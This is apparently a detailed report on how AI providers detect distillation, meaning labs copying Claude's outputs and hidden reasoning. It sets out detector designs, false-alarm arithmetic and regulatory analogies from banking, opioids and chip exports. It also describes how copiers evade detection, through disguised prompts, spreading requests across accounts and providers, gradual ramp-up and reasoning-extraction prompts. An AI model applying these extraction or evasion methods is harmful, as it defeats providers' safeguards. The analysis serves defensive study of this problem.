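Some attempts to extract reasoning are much harder to explain innocently. One laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for revealing its hidden reasoning, and used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Another told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. The classifiers Anthropic built to detect extraction were among the defences behind the drop of up to 99% that *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported.

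A provider can respond to a flagged request without banning the customer. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on protecting image generators, reports that when Claude Fable 5's detector flags a request related to distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. An honest customer then gets a weaker answer but keeps the account. The paper describes such detection as useful for sorting suspicious traffic but not enough to prevent distillation.

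### Honest work that looks like copying

A company that builds a customer-service chatbot may ask Claude to score thousands of the chatbot's replies against a checklist. DeepSeek's requests for checklist scoring could look the same, but it used the scores to train its own model. Zhipu made its purpose even harder to see by using two providers. It had another American company's model solve hacking problems and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions, so its requests to Claude resembled ordinary testing.

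Honest customers also ask for synthetic data, which is invented to stand in for real records. A hospital might want 50,000 fictional patient files to test new software without exposing anyone's medical history. OpenAI even lets customers train classifiers on its models' outputs.

Automated coding can match several warning signs at once. A coding agent may include the same long instructions in every request, run through the night and send requests only about software. Copiers particularly want coding data, so a provider can't dismiss this pattern as harmless.

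A detector can also mistake evaluation for distillation. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, simulated customers who tested a model on the GSM8K mathematics problems from three or ten accounts. The detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Khilar had designed it to recognise artificially generated training data, but it flagged coordinated questions written by people even more often, because it was reacting to groups of accounts that had all moved to an unusual topic.

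### How well detectors do in tests

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared batches of 1,500 incoming requests with past requests known to be honest. Their software turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Requests on similar subjects get similar lists. The software then calculates

difference = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the honest batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches)

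If both batches contain the same mix of requests, the terms roughly cancel. If a copier has filled the new batch with medical questions, those questions resemble each other more than they resemble the honest requests, so the difference grows. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so a provider wouldn't need examples of copying.

The detector was tested on 14 combinations of copying and honest traffic. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of copying. It caught 94% of batches when copying made up a tenth of the requests, but only 59% when it made up a twentieth. Older detectors did much worse. One, designed to protect image classifiers, raised alarms for 52% of honest users and 49% of copiers, so it was no better than guessing.

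Much of the honest traffic in these tests came from fixed datasets, such as film reviews and news articles. Khilar tried the same method on WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and aimed for false alarms in 1% of weeks. The actual rate was 11.6%, and the method caught 60% of the campaigns that sent generated mathematics problems. Real users often send similar queries without intending to coordinate. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, or a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts.

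Khilar's best detector looks for accounts whose requests differ from normal traffic in the same direction, even if each account differs only slightly. Khilar fixed its design before testing it on 17 later weeks of WildChat. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week. To find out how much evading detection would weaken a copier's model, Khilar also trained a small student model on 3,000 exchanges from each kind of campaign and measured how much its accuracy on GSM8K improved.

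| What the campaign sent | Weeks in which the detector caught it | Student's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from a public mathematics dataset | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half such problems, half ordinary requests | 50–96%, depending on the test | 7.6 points |
| Problems rewritten in the style of real users | Evaded detection, in earlier weeks only | 4.4 points |
| Real users' requests, with extra mathematics | 4% or less | 2.2 points |

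The detector raised false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. Campaigns that evaded it taught the student less than half as much as an undisguised campaign would have. These results are encouraging for providers, but the student was tiny and could solve only 3.5% of the problems before training. Another small model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from just 100 mathematics prompts, and disguised prompts taught it equally well. The Chinese laboratories might therefore lose very little by disguising their prompts when they want to improve a skill their models already have.

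The copiers in these tests were also unusually easy to find, because they made up 14 to 50% of the accounts. Khilar found no detector that worked reliably when copiers made up 2.5% or less, and fifty copiers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%.

Timing can reveal connections that the content of the requests does not. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 API keys. Each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request with a different key, so at most eight keys are busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon becomes active. Forty unrelated users would not take turns like this. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures the pattern with a ratio:

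R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each key

Unrelated keys give a ratio of about 1, and keys used in turns give a lower ratio. If a provider already knew a fifth of a campaign's keys, timing could help it find the rest. After 20 minutes, the method ranked a campaign's key as more suspicious than an unrelated key 92 to 100% of the time for several kinds of campaign.

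But a legitimate company that divides work among its own keys produces the same pattern, so timing adds little when the provider already knows that the keys belong to one company. It would help more if a data vendor's software were secretly using keys from several companies. Timing would not reveal 50 engineers who each ran a separate script with their own key, because requests from those keys would not alternate.

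A provider could also slow down suspected accounts at random times and check whether their work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98% of the time.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if copying is rare. Let r be the share of requests that are illicit, d the chance that the classifier flags an illicit request, and f the chance that it flags an honest one. The share of flags that are right is

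r × d ÷ [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

The table is for a hypothetical classifier that detects 90% of illicit requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The 0.1% is the upper limit Anthropic reports for its own classifiers.

| Illicit requests | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
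| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Good vetting makes this problem worse. If an identity check kept out 99% of illicit requests and no honest ones, it could reduce the illicit share of all requests from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. That would prevent most of the copying, but the classifier would still wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million honest requests. The provider's staff would have to review about 112 flags to find a correct one.

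If one request in 100,000 is illicit, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000 for half the flags to be right. A provider would need a very large sample of honest requests to measure a rate that low. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a trap for copiers, reports no false alarms in 500 simulated honest sessions, but a true rate as high as 0.6% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

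The classifier would also falsely flag some honest customers far more often than others. A company that tests AI models might trigger it every day, while a bakery might never do so. If the provider banned customers after a few flags, most of those it banned would be testing companies.

### Pooling evidence across a whole customer

A provider can get more reliable evidence by adding up the flags from everyone who uses a company's account. In the earlier example, a bank made 20,000 honest exchanges a week while a contractor's engineer secretly made 2,000 more. At the rates in the table, the honest exchanges would produce about 20 flags a week and the engineer's about 1,800, so the provider would almost certainly notice.

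Now suppose the engineer disguises the requests so well that the classifier flags only 0.5% of them, or ten a week. The bank's total rises from about 20 flags to 30, which could be chance, because the weekly number of false flags would typically vary by √20, or about 4.5. Over k weeks, however, the extra flags grow faster than the random variation:

strength of evidence = 10k ÷ √(20k) ≈ 2.2√k

After nine weeks, the total number of flags would exceed the normal level by 6.7 times the typical variation. Chance would almost never produce such an excess if false flags occurred independently, but they often come in groups. One evaluation could easily cause a hundred false flags in an afternoon. The provider would therefore need to ask the bank what it had been doing, and a contract limiting the bank to code review would make the answer easier to check.

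Liu and colleagues also found that larger samples made copying easier to detect. When 5% of the traffic was copying, their detector caught 1% of batches of 100 requests and 74% of batches of 1,500. The engineer's requests would be about 10% of the bank's traffic, but only about 0.1% if the provider combined it with the traffic of 100 similar banks. Examining each company's traffic separately is therefore much better than pooling it.

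The provider also needs a reliable record of the company's normal use. Liu and colleagues' detector compared batches of requests with a set assumed to be honest. When 5% of that set was copying, the detector flagged 63% of honest batches and missed nearly all batches in which 5% of the requests were copying. A gradual start can cause the same problem. When Khilar's simulated copiers slowly increased their activity, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. A front company that copies from its first day has no honest history, so the provider would have to compare it with similar companies.

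Pooling makes the number of flags manageable, although the base-rate problem remains. If ten of a provider's 10,000 business customers were copying, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others would flag nine copiers and 30 honest companies, few enough for the provider's staff to investigate. But if the evidence took nine weeks to accumulate, an engineer who wanted only 1,000 examples would have finished in the first week. Pooling protects better against someone collecting a broad set of a million examples.

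### What covert learning proves

Theoretical work suggests that some copiers could escape even perfect monitoring of their queries. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that, for certain simple functions, someone learning from a source of answers can disguise their queries so that an observer who reads every query and response learns no more than random examples would reveal.

Suppose a model takes four bits and indicates whether a hidden selection of them contains an odd number of ones. A copier wants the answer for 1000 without revealing its interest. It first asks about two random inputs, 0110 and 1011. It then adds both to 1000 position by position, writing 1 where the sum is odd and 0 where it is even. This gives 0101, and the copier asks about that instead of 1000.

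If the hidden selection is positions one and three, the model answers 1 for 0110, 0 for 1011 and 0 for 0101. Adding the answers gives 1, the correct answer for 1000, which the copier never asked about.

An observer could still work out which random inputs the copier had combined. To prevent this, Canetti and Karchmer use much longer inputs and flip a few random bits in the disguised query. Undoing the disguise would then require solving Learning Parity with Noise, a problem cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The flipped bits may make some of the answers the copier receives wrong, but the method is designed to recover from these errors.

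Canetti and Karchmer also did this for decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of simple tests. In *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction*, Karchmer (2022) applied the idea to any efficient defence that detects copying based on the distribution of a customer's queries. If a strong form of the assumption about Learning Parity with Noise holds, no such defence can let honest customers use a decision tree freely and also reliably stop somebody from copying it.

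These proofs do not carry over directly to language models. They cover much simpler functions, and the disguised queries in the original method look like random bits, while honest customers send Claude meaningful sentences. Karchmer extended the method to some less uniform inputs, but the parts of each input must still be independent of one another, unlike the words in a sentence. *Covert Quantum Learning* extends the theory to quantum data, which doesn't help with language either.

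A more basic difference is that distillation works with ordinary examples, whereas *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) points out that the original covert learning model is meaningful only when learning from random examples is too hard. Someone copying Claude's coding ability can learn from common programming tasks and may not need cryptographic disguise.

Khilar gives a simpler limit that does apply to language models. Suppose the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, and groups of honest users who behave exactly like the copiers appear in a share π of weeks. Then

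chance of catching the copiers ≤ α ÷ π

If α is 1% and π is 10%, a detector that relies on queries can catch at most 10% of copiers. This limit assumes that the copiers' requests match the honest ones exactly, which is difficult to achieve with invented requests. When Khilar had a model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of real users, only 7.9% passed as genuine.

A company that forwards its own users' requests doesn't have to invent queries. Moonshot's network of 5,380 accounts forwarded only about six requests per account per day. Anthropic still discovered the network, but it could examine account metadata as well as queries. Khilar did not simulate such a service, so it is unknown how well a provider could detect one from its queries alone.

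### Training on ordinary work

The simplest way for a vetted customer to avoid detection is to send no unusual requests. The bank's genuine code reviews would give it a million exchanges in 50 weeks. It could save them all and later train a model on them without sending Claude any extra requests.

The provider can't identify this plan through monitoring, however much evidence it pools, because a bank that intends to train a model would send exactly the same requests as one that doesn't.

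A student model trained on these records would learn mostly about code review. A laboratory that wanted a broader model would need records from companies in many fields, which it could buy from data vendors, as SenseTime did. Each company's traffic would still look normal because its staff had been doing their normal work. To discover the copying, the provider would need other evidence, such as a hidden mark in the outputs, an audit or a witness.

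### What the provider cannot see

Under a zero data retention agreement, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider's staff have no text to review later.

Anthropic restricted this arrangement for its strongest models in June 2026. It began keeping all prompts and responses for 30 days, even if this contradicted a customer's existing contract, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic promised to use the text only for safety, not to train new models, and to log every time its staff read it.

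Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that companies with sensitive data objected to the data retention rule and that Anthropic was backing away from it by September. Retention is still the default, despite the headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of retention for models such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5, including on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A customer is exempt only if Anthropic expressly agrees, for example under its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

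The retention rule leaves large gaps. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that a company without retention can switch it on only for the workspace that needs a covered model. An engineer in another workspace could use an older model and leave no saved text. When the rule began, Anthropic let eligible customers keep using earlier models under their existing agreements. Copiers clearly find earlier models useful, since Alibaba's campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

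Thirty days is also less than half the nine weeks the provider needed in the bank example. A provider could keep weekly counts of flags after deleting the text, if its contracts allowed it. It would then know that something had been unusual for two months, but could check only the most recent requests to find out why.

A customer can also divide its requests between Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms. Unless the companies combine their records, none of them sees all the requests. For models outside the retention rule, Amazon's promise not to share Bedrock users' text with model providers may prevent the companies from combining records.

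Intermediaries can hide copying among other people's requests. Liu and colleagues' detector missed two-fifths of batches when copying made up 5% of the traffic, and the share could be much lower, say 1%, at a routing service with thousands of users. The routing service could examine each user separately, but the provider may not know which requests came from the same person.

Even when the provider has the text, reading it may expose secrets unrelated to distillation. While investigating the requests that Moonshot forwarded, Anthropic found internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies. An engineer had submitted them, believing the model was Moonshot's own. A law firm's requests might contain a client's defence, and a hospital's might contain medical records.

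Khilar recommends that a person review alarms before the provider acts on them. This protects honest customers from automatic bans but requires the provider's staff to read those customers' work. If only one request in 100,000 were illicit and staff reviewed every alarm at the rates above, they would read roughly 111 honest requests for each illicit one.

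## What banks, chip exporters and drug distributors learned about vetted customers

Other businesses have dealt with identified customers for much longer than AI providers. A money launderer can open a bank account with a genuine passport, a licensed pharmacy can sell painkillers to drug dealers, and a registered trading company can send American chips on to China. In all three industries, US rules require someone to keep monitoring customers after the identity check.

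| Trade | What the first check establishes | What somebody watches afterwards | Who has to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Who the customer is and who owns it | Whether transactions fit the account's purpose | The bank |
| Opioid painkillers | That the pharmacy has a valid registration | The size, pattern and frequency of its orders | The distributor, which reports to the government |
| Advanced chips | Who the buyer is and what it says it will do | Where the goods are and who uses them | The exporter and government inspectors |

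These rules often produced a warning, but the people who received it frequently ignored it or took years to act.

### What a bank has to know about an account

A US bank has to find out what an account is for and then check that the customer uses it that way. According to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators, the bank must first learn enough about the customer's purpose to develop a risk profile. It must then monitor the account, report suspicious transactions and, for riskier customers, keep its information up to date. NCUA's *Customer Due Diligence* explains that the profile may include the kinds of transactions the customer is likely to make, which helps the bank recognise unusual ones.

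Suppose a bakery tells its bank that it expects to take in $30,000 a month, mostly by card, and to spend it on wages and flour. The bank records this and rates the bakery low-risk. A year later the bakery starts depositing $40,000 in cash every day and wiring it abroad the same afternoon. The owner's identity is still verified, but the bakery's activity no longer matches what the bank recorded, so the bank has to ask why.

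If the bank finds no reasonable explanation, it files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Under the rules that applied in the TD Bank case below, a bank generally had to report suspicious activity involving at least $5,000, and it usually had 30 days to file. It didn't have to prove a crime, and it could not tell the customer about the report. Investigators could then compare the report with reports from other banks.

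TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, neglected these duties for almost a decade. On 10 October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that included money laundering, and it and its parent company agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN imposed a further $1.3 billion penalty. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* blames senior executives who, between 2014 and 2023, put a "flat cost paradigm", a policy of holding budgets level, ahead of updating the bank's controls.

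TD left trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored each year, and FinCEN found that it had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious ones worth about $1.5 billion. The unmonitored transactions included some that TD knew carried a high risk of abuse, according to Adeyemo (2024) in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Press Conference*. TD's written policies also alluded to extra controls for customers who dealt in cryptocurrency. Blockworks' *TD Bank failed to disclose 'suspicious' crypto transactions* reports that one such group received over $650 million from a single exchange platform, and that FinCEN saw no evidence that TD had ever applied those controls.

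Bank employees also helped some of the criminals. ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement* reported that a drug trafficking group bribed employees and laundered more than $470 million in cash. Better monitoring software might have flagged the deposits, but the bank would still have needed honest employees to review the alerts.

The case can't show how well monitoring works, because TD did so little of it. Adeyemo contrasted TD with its peers, which suggests that other banks did better, though an official announcing a record penalty has reason to present the offender as exceptional. The case is better evidence about incentives, since monitoring cost TD money while the laundering harmed other people. TD underspent on monitoring for years before the government's penalty made doing so expensive.

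In February 2026 the US regulator FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. The order left ongoing monitoring of what customers do in place, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Grants Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*. FinCEN wanted to reduce duplicate paperwork, and evidently thought repeated ownership checks were easier to give up than monitoring.

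### Licensed pharmacies and unusual orders

Opioid distributors in the United States and the pharmacies that buy from them must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a distributor to make a good-faith inquiry into whether its customer is registered. A pharmacy that supplies drug dealers can pass this identity check, so the distributor must also run a system to detect suspicious orders and report them to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

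A distributor that reports an order can simply refuse to fill it. To ship the order, it must first investigate and establish that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

The best account of how this worked in practice is *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a federal appeals court decision about a company that supplied pharmacies nationwide. In 2009, Masters paid $500,000 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies, and it promised to build a better monitoring system.

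The new computer program set a limit for each drug a pharmacy bought, equal to the pharmacy's highest monthly total in the previous six months. If that total was 10,000 doses of oxycodone, the program held the order that took the pharmacy past 10,000 in any 30-day period. It also held orders that came more often than before or at odd times. An employee then had to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently, and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month.

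The program held orders, but hundreds of times Masters neither reported nor investigated them. Employees deleted some orders, and reduced others until they looked normal and then filled them. They marked some orders as filled "with reservation" and didn't tell the DEA what the reservation was.

When employees did ask for an explanation, they often accepted it without checking. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre. Masters had no record of the homes' names or how many people lived there. Another pharmacy said that controlled drugs made up 30% of its prescriptions, but the figure in its own records was nearly 70%. A third was paying Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was unclear how the pharmacy could profit from insured patients.

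None of these facts appears on a pharmacy's licence. Masters could learn them only by asking what the customer was doing with the drugs and checking the answer against evidence the customer didn't control. An AI provider that limits a customer to a declared use would have to do much the same.

The case also depended on how much evidence should trigger a report. An administrative judge thought Masters had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and found just one violation. The head of the DEA rejected that standard because a suspicion can rest on slight evidence, and revoked Masters' registration. The appeals court upheld the decision.

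A low threshold for flagging customers is easier to defend when a flag leads to a report or a question than when it leads to a ban. Honest pharmacies sometimes place strange orders. The DEA acknowledged in its *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* that a pharmacy may need to replace stock after looting. AI providers also have reason to ask before they ban, since most of their flags may involve honest customers.

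### Reports that nobody could use

Even a conscientious distributor saw only part of what a pharmacy bought, because the pharmacy could also order from other distributors. The DEA was supposed to combine the evidence from different distributors. Its main database received reports of more than 72 million transactions a year from about 1,250 companies, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But the DEA made little use of automated analysis, and some field offices kept suspicious-order reports on paper.

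Its separate database of suspicious orders was worse. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in 2019 that the database held reports from only eight of the roughly 1,400 companies required to file them. Most companies sent their reports to field offices, which never added them to the database.

In February 2018 the DEA gave distributors a tool that showed how many other distributors had supplied a customer in the previous six months. It could check only one pharmacy at a time, although some distributors supplied thousands every day. A copier who divides requests among several AI providers and cloud platforms also benefits when suppliers can't easily see a customer's dealings with other suppliers.

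Limits on quantity didn't solve the problem either. The DEA sets national production quotas for opioids, yet it approved a 400% increase in oxycodone output between 2002 and 2013 (Axios, *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production*, 2019). It sets no limits for individual pharmacies and leaves distributors to choose their own thresholds. Masters' method was weak because each month of larger orders raised the limit for later months. A pharmacy that had supplied dealers from the start would also have begun with a high limit.

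Deaths from prescription painkillers more than quadrupled between 1999 and the Masters decision in 2017. Many other things contributed, including how doctors prescribed, and nobody can say how many people would have died without the reporting rule. The DEA stopped Masters only after a settlement, a second investigation and years of further sales.

### Chips that move on after a lawful sale

An exporter of advanced chips may need a licence that depends on what the buyer promises to do with them. Such promises are weak evidence of what the buyer will do. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that the US government approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though those companies were likely to break their promises not to share it with China's defence sector (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing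 Transparency Law*, 2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, therefore inspects some buyers. Its specialists check shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for red flags, such as a new trading company ordering enough servers for a large data centre. An officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as agreed.

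The officer recommends a rating of "favorable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or had disappeared. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), examined 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus.

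| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

Officers failed to reach a conclusion more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation, even though they were looking for physical goods at a known address. The State Department checks weapons exports separately, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reported that fewer than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable. Neither figure measures how often exports in general are diverted, because officials choose to check shipments that already look risky.

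The Bureau of Industry and Security also checks very few exports. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks on controlled goods of every kind in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. In China and Hong Kong, the bureau selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports for inspection in fiscal year 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. Most of those exports probably needed no inspection, so the ratio makes the coverage look worse than it was.

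The bureau's follow-up after selection is harder to excuse. A second report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), examined 642 such checks over five years. The bureau had left 99 of them open, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the bureau's watch list, so those companies could have avoided extra scrutiny on their next orders. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the computer system could not alert them to overdue checks.

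In the largest alleged case of chip diversion, federal prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro. If the charges are true, the identity of each immediate buyer did not reliably show where the servers would end up, and someone inside the seller helped hide their destination. The government suspects a similar route in the case of Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that it blacklisted in November.

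The bureau's biggest recent settlements were for supplying companies on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to a $95 million penalty in 2025, and Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to a $252 million penalty in 2026. Investigators in such cases have to establish who received the goods, which is usually easier than proving what a permitted buyer meant to do with them.

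The government now relies less on promises from blacklisted companies. The bureau says it granted them only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. Its report is openly partisan, but the change is large. When officials could not trust customers' stated purposes, they went back to refusing customers based on who they were. Refusing customers this way is much less useful against an unknown front company, or against an honest bank with a dishonest contractor.

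### What an inspector can count

Drugs and chips have an advantage over text, which is that they can go missing. An inspector who knows what a pharmacy bought and dispensed can calculate

missing doses = opening stock + purchases − doses dispensed or destroyed − closing stock

The DEA describes its system as closed, meaning that a registered business should be able to account for every dose until a patient receives it or someone destroys it. If a pharmacy starts the month with 2,000 doses, buys 10,000, dispenses 7,000 and has 1,000 left, it has to explain what happened to the other 4,000. GAO suggested that the DEA use its data to run this kind of comparison automatically.

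The same calculation is useless for a model's outputs. A server that a buyer has sent to China is no longer in the buyer's data centre, but if somebody copied a company's 20,000 Claude responses to a laboratory, an inspector could still find all 20,000 on the company's systems.

A pharmacy that supplies dealers has to order more than its patients need or leave some of them without medicine, which is why unusual orders were such a good warning. A suspicious-order rule for AI could catch the engineer who collected extra outputs through the bank's account. It would not catch a bank that trained a model on its ordinary code reviews, because the bank would need no extra outputs.

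Banks have a different advantage because money launderers move money through bank accounts, where the bank can see the transfers that make up the crime. An AI provider sees a customer buy the text, but doesn't see the customer resell it or anyone train a model on it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 paper, proposes extending know-your-customer rules from finance to computing power, where the comparison with banking fits fairly well. A company that rents out chips can measure how many a customer uses and for how long, and a large training run occupies many of them. But a student model's developer might rent chips from a company that has no connection with the teacher's provider. To link the training to the teacher's outputs, someone would have to combine the chip company's records with the provider's, and the two might have no name in common.

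In other respects, AI providers are better placed than the older trades. Masters knew how many pills a pharmacy ordered but never saw a prescription, whereas a provider can usually read each request. A provider can also stop serving a customer within seconds, while an exporter can't recall a chip. These advantages matter most while the customer is still collecting outputs. A slow investigation afterwards would be of little use, because the copied model would be long out of date by the time it ended. The export bureau opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and had closed only seven when the auditors looked, since such cases generally take four to five years.

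Providers also have a stronger motive than Masters did to act on a warning. Masters earned money from suspicious orders and bore little of the harm, but a provider may lose business to a distilled copy of its model. A cloud platform or routing service that sells access to Claude is much closer to Masters' position because it doesn't own the model.
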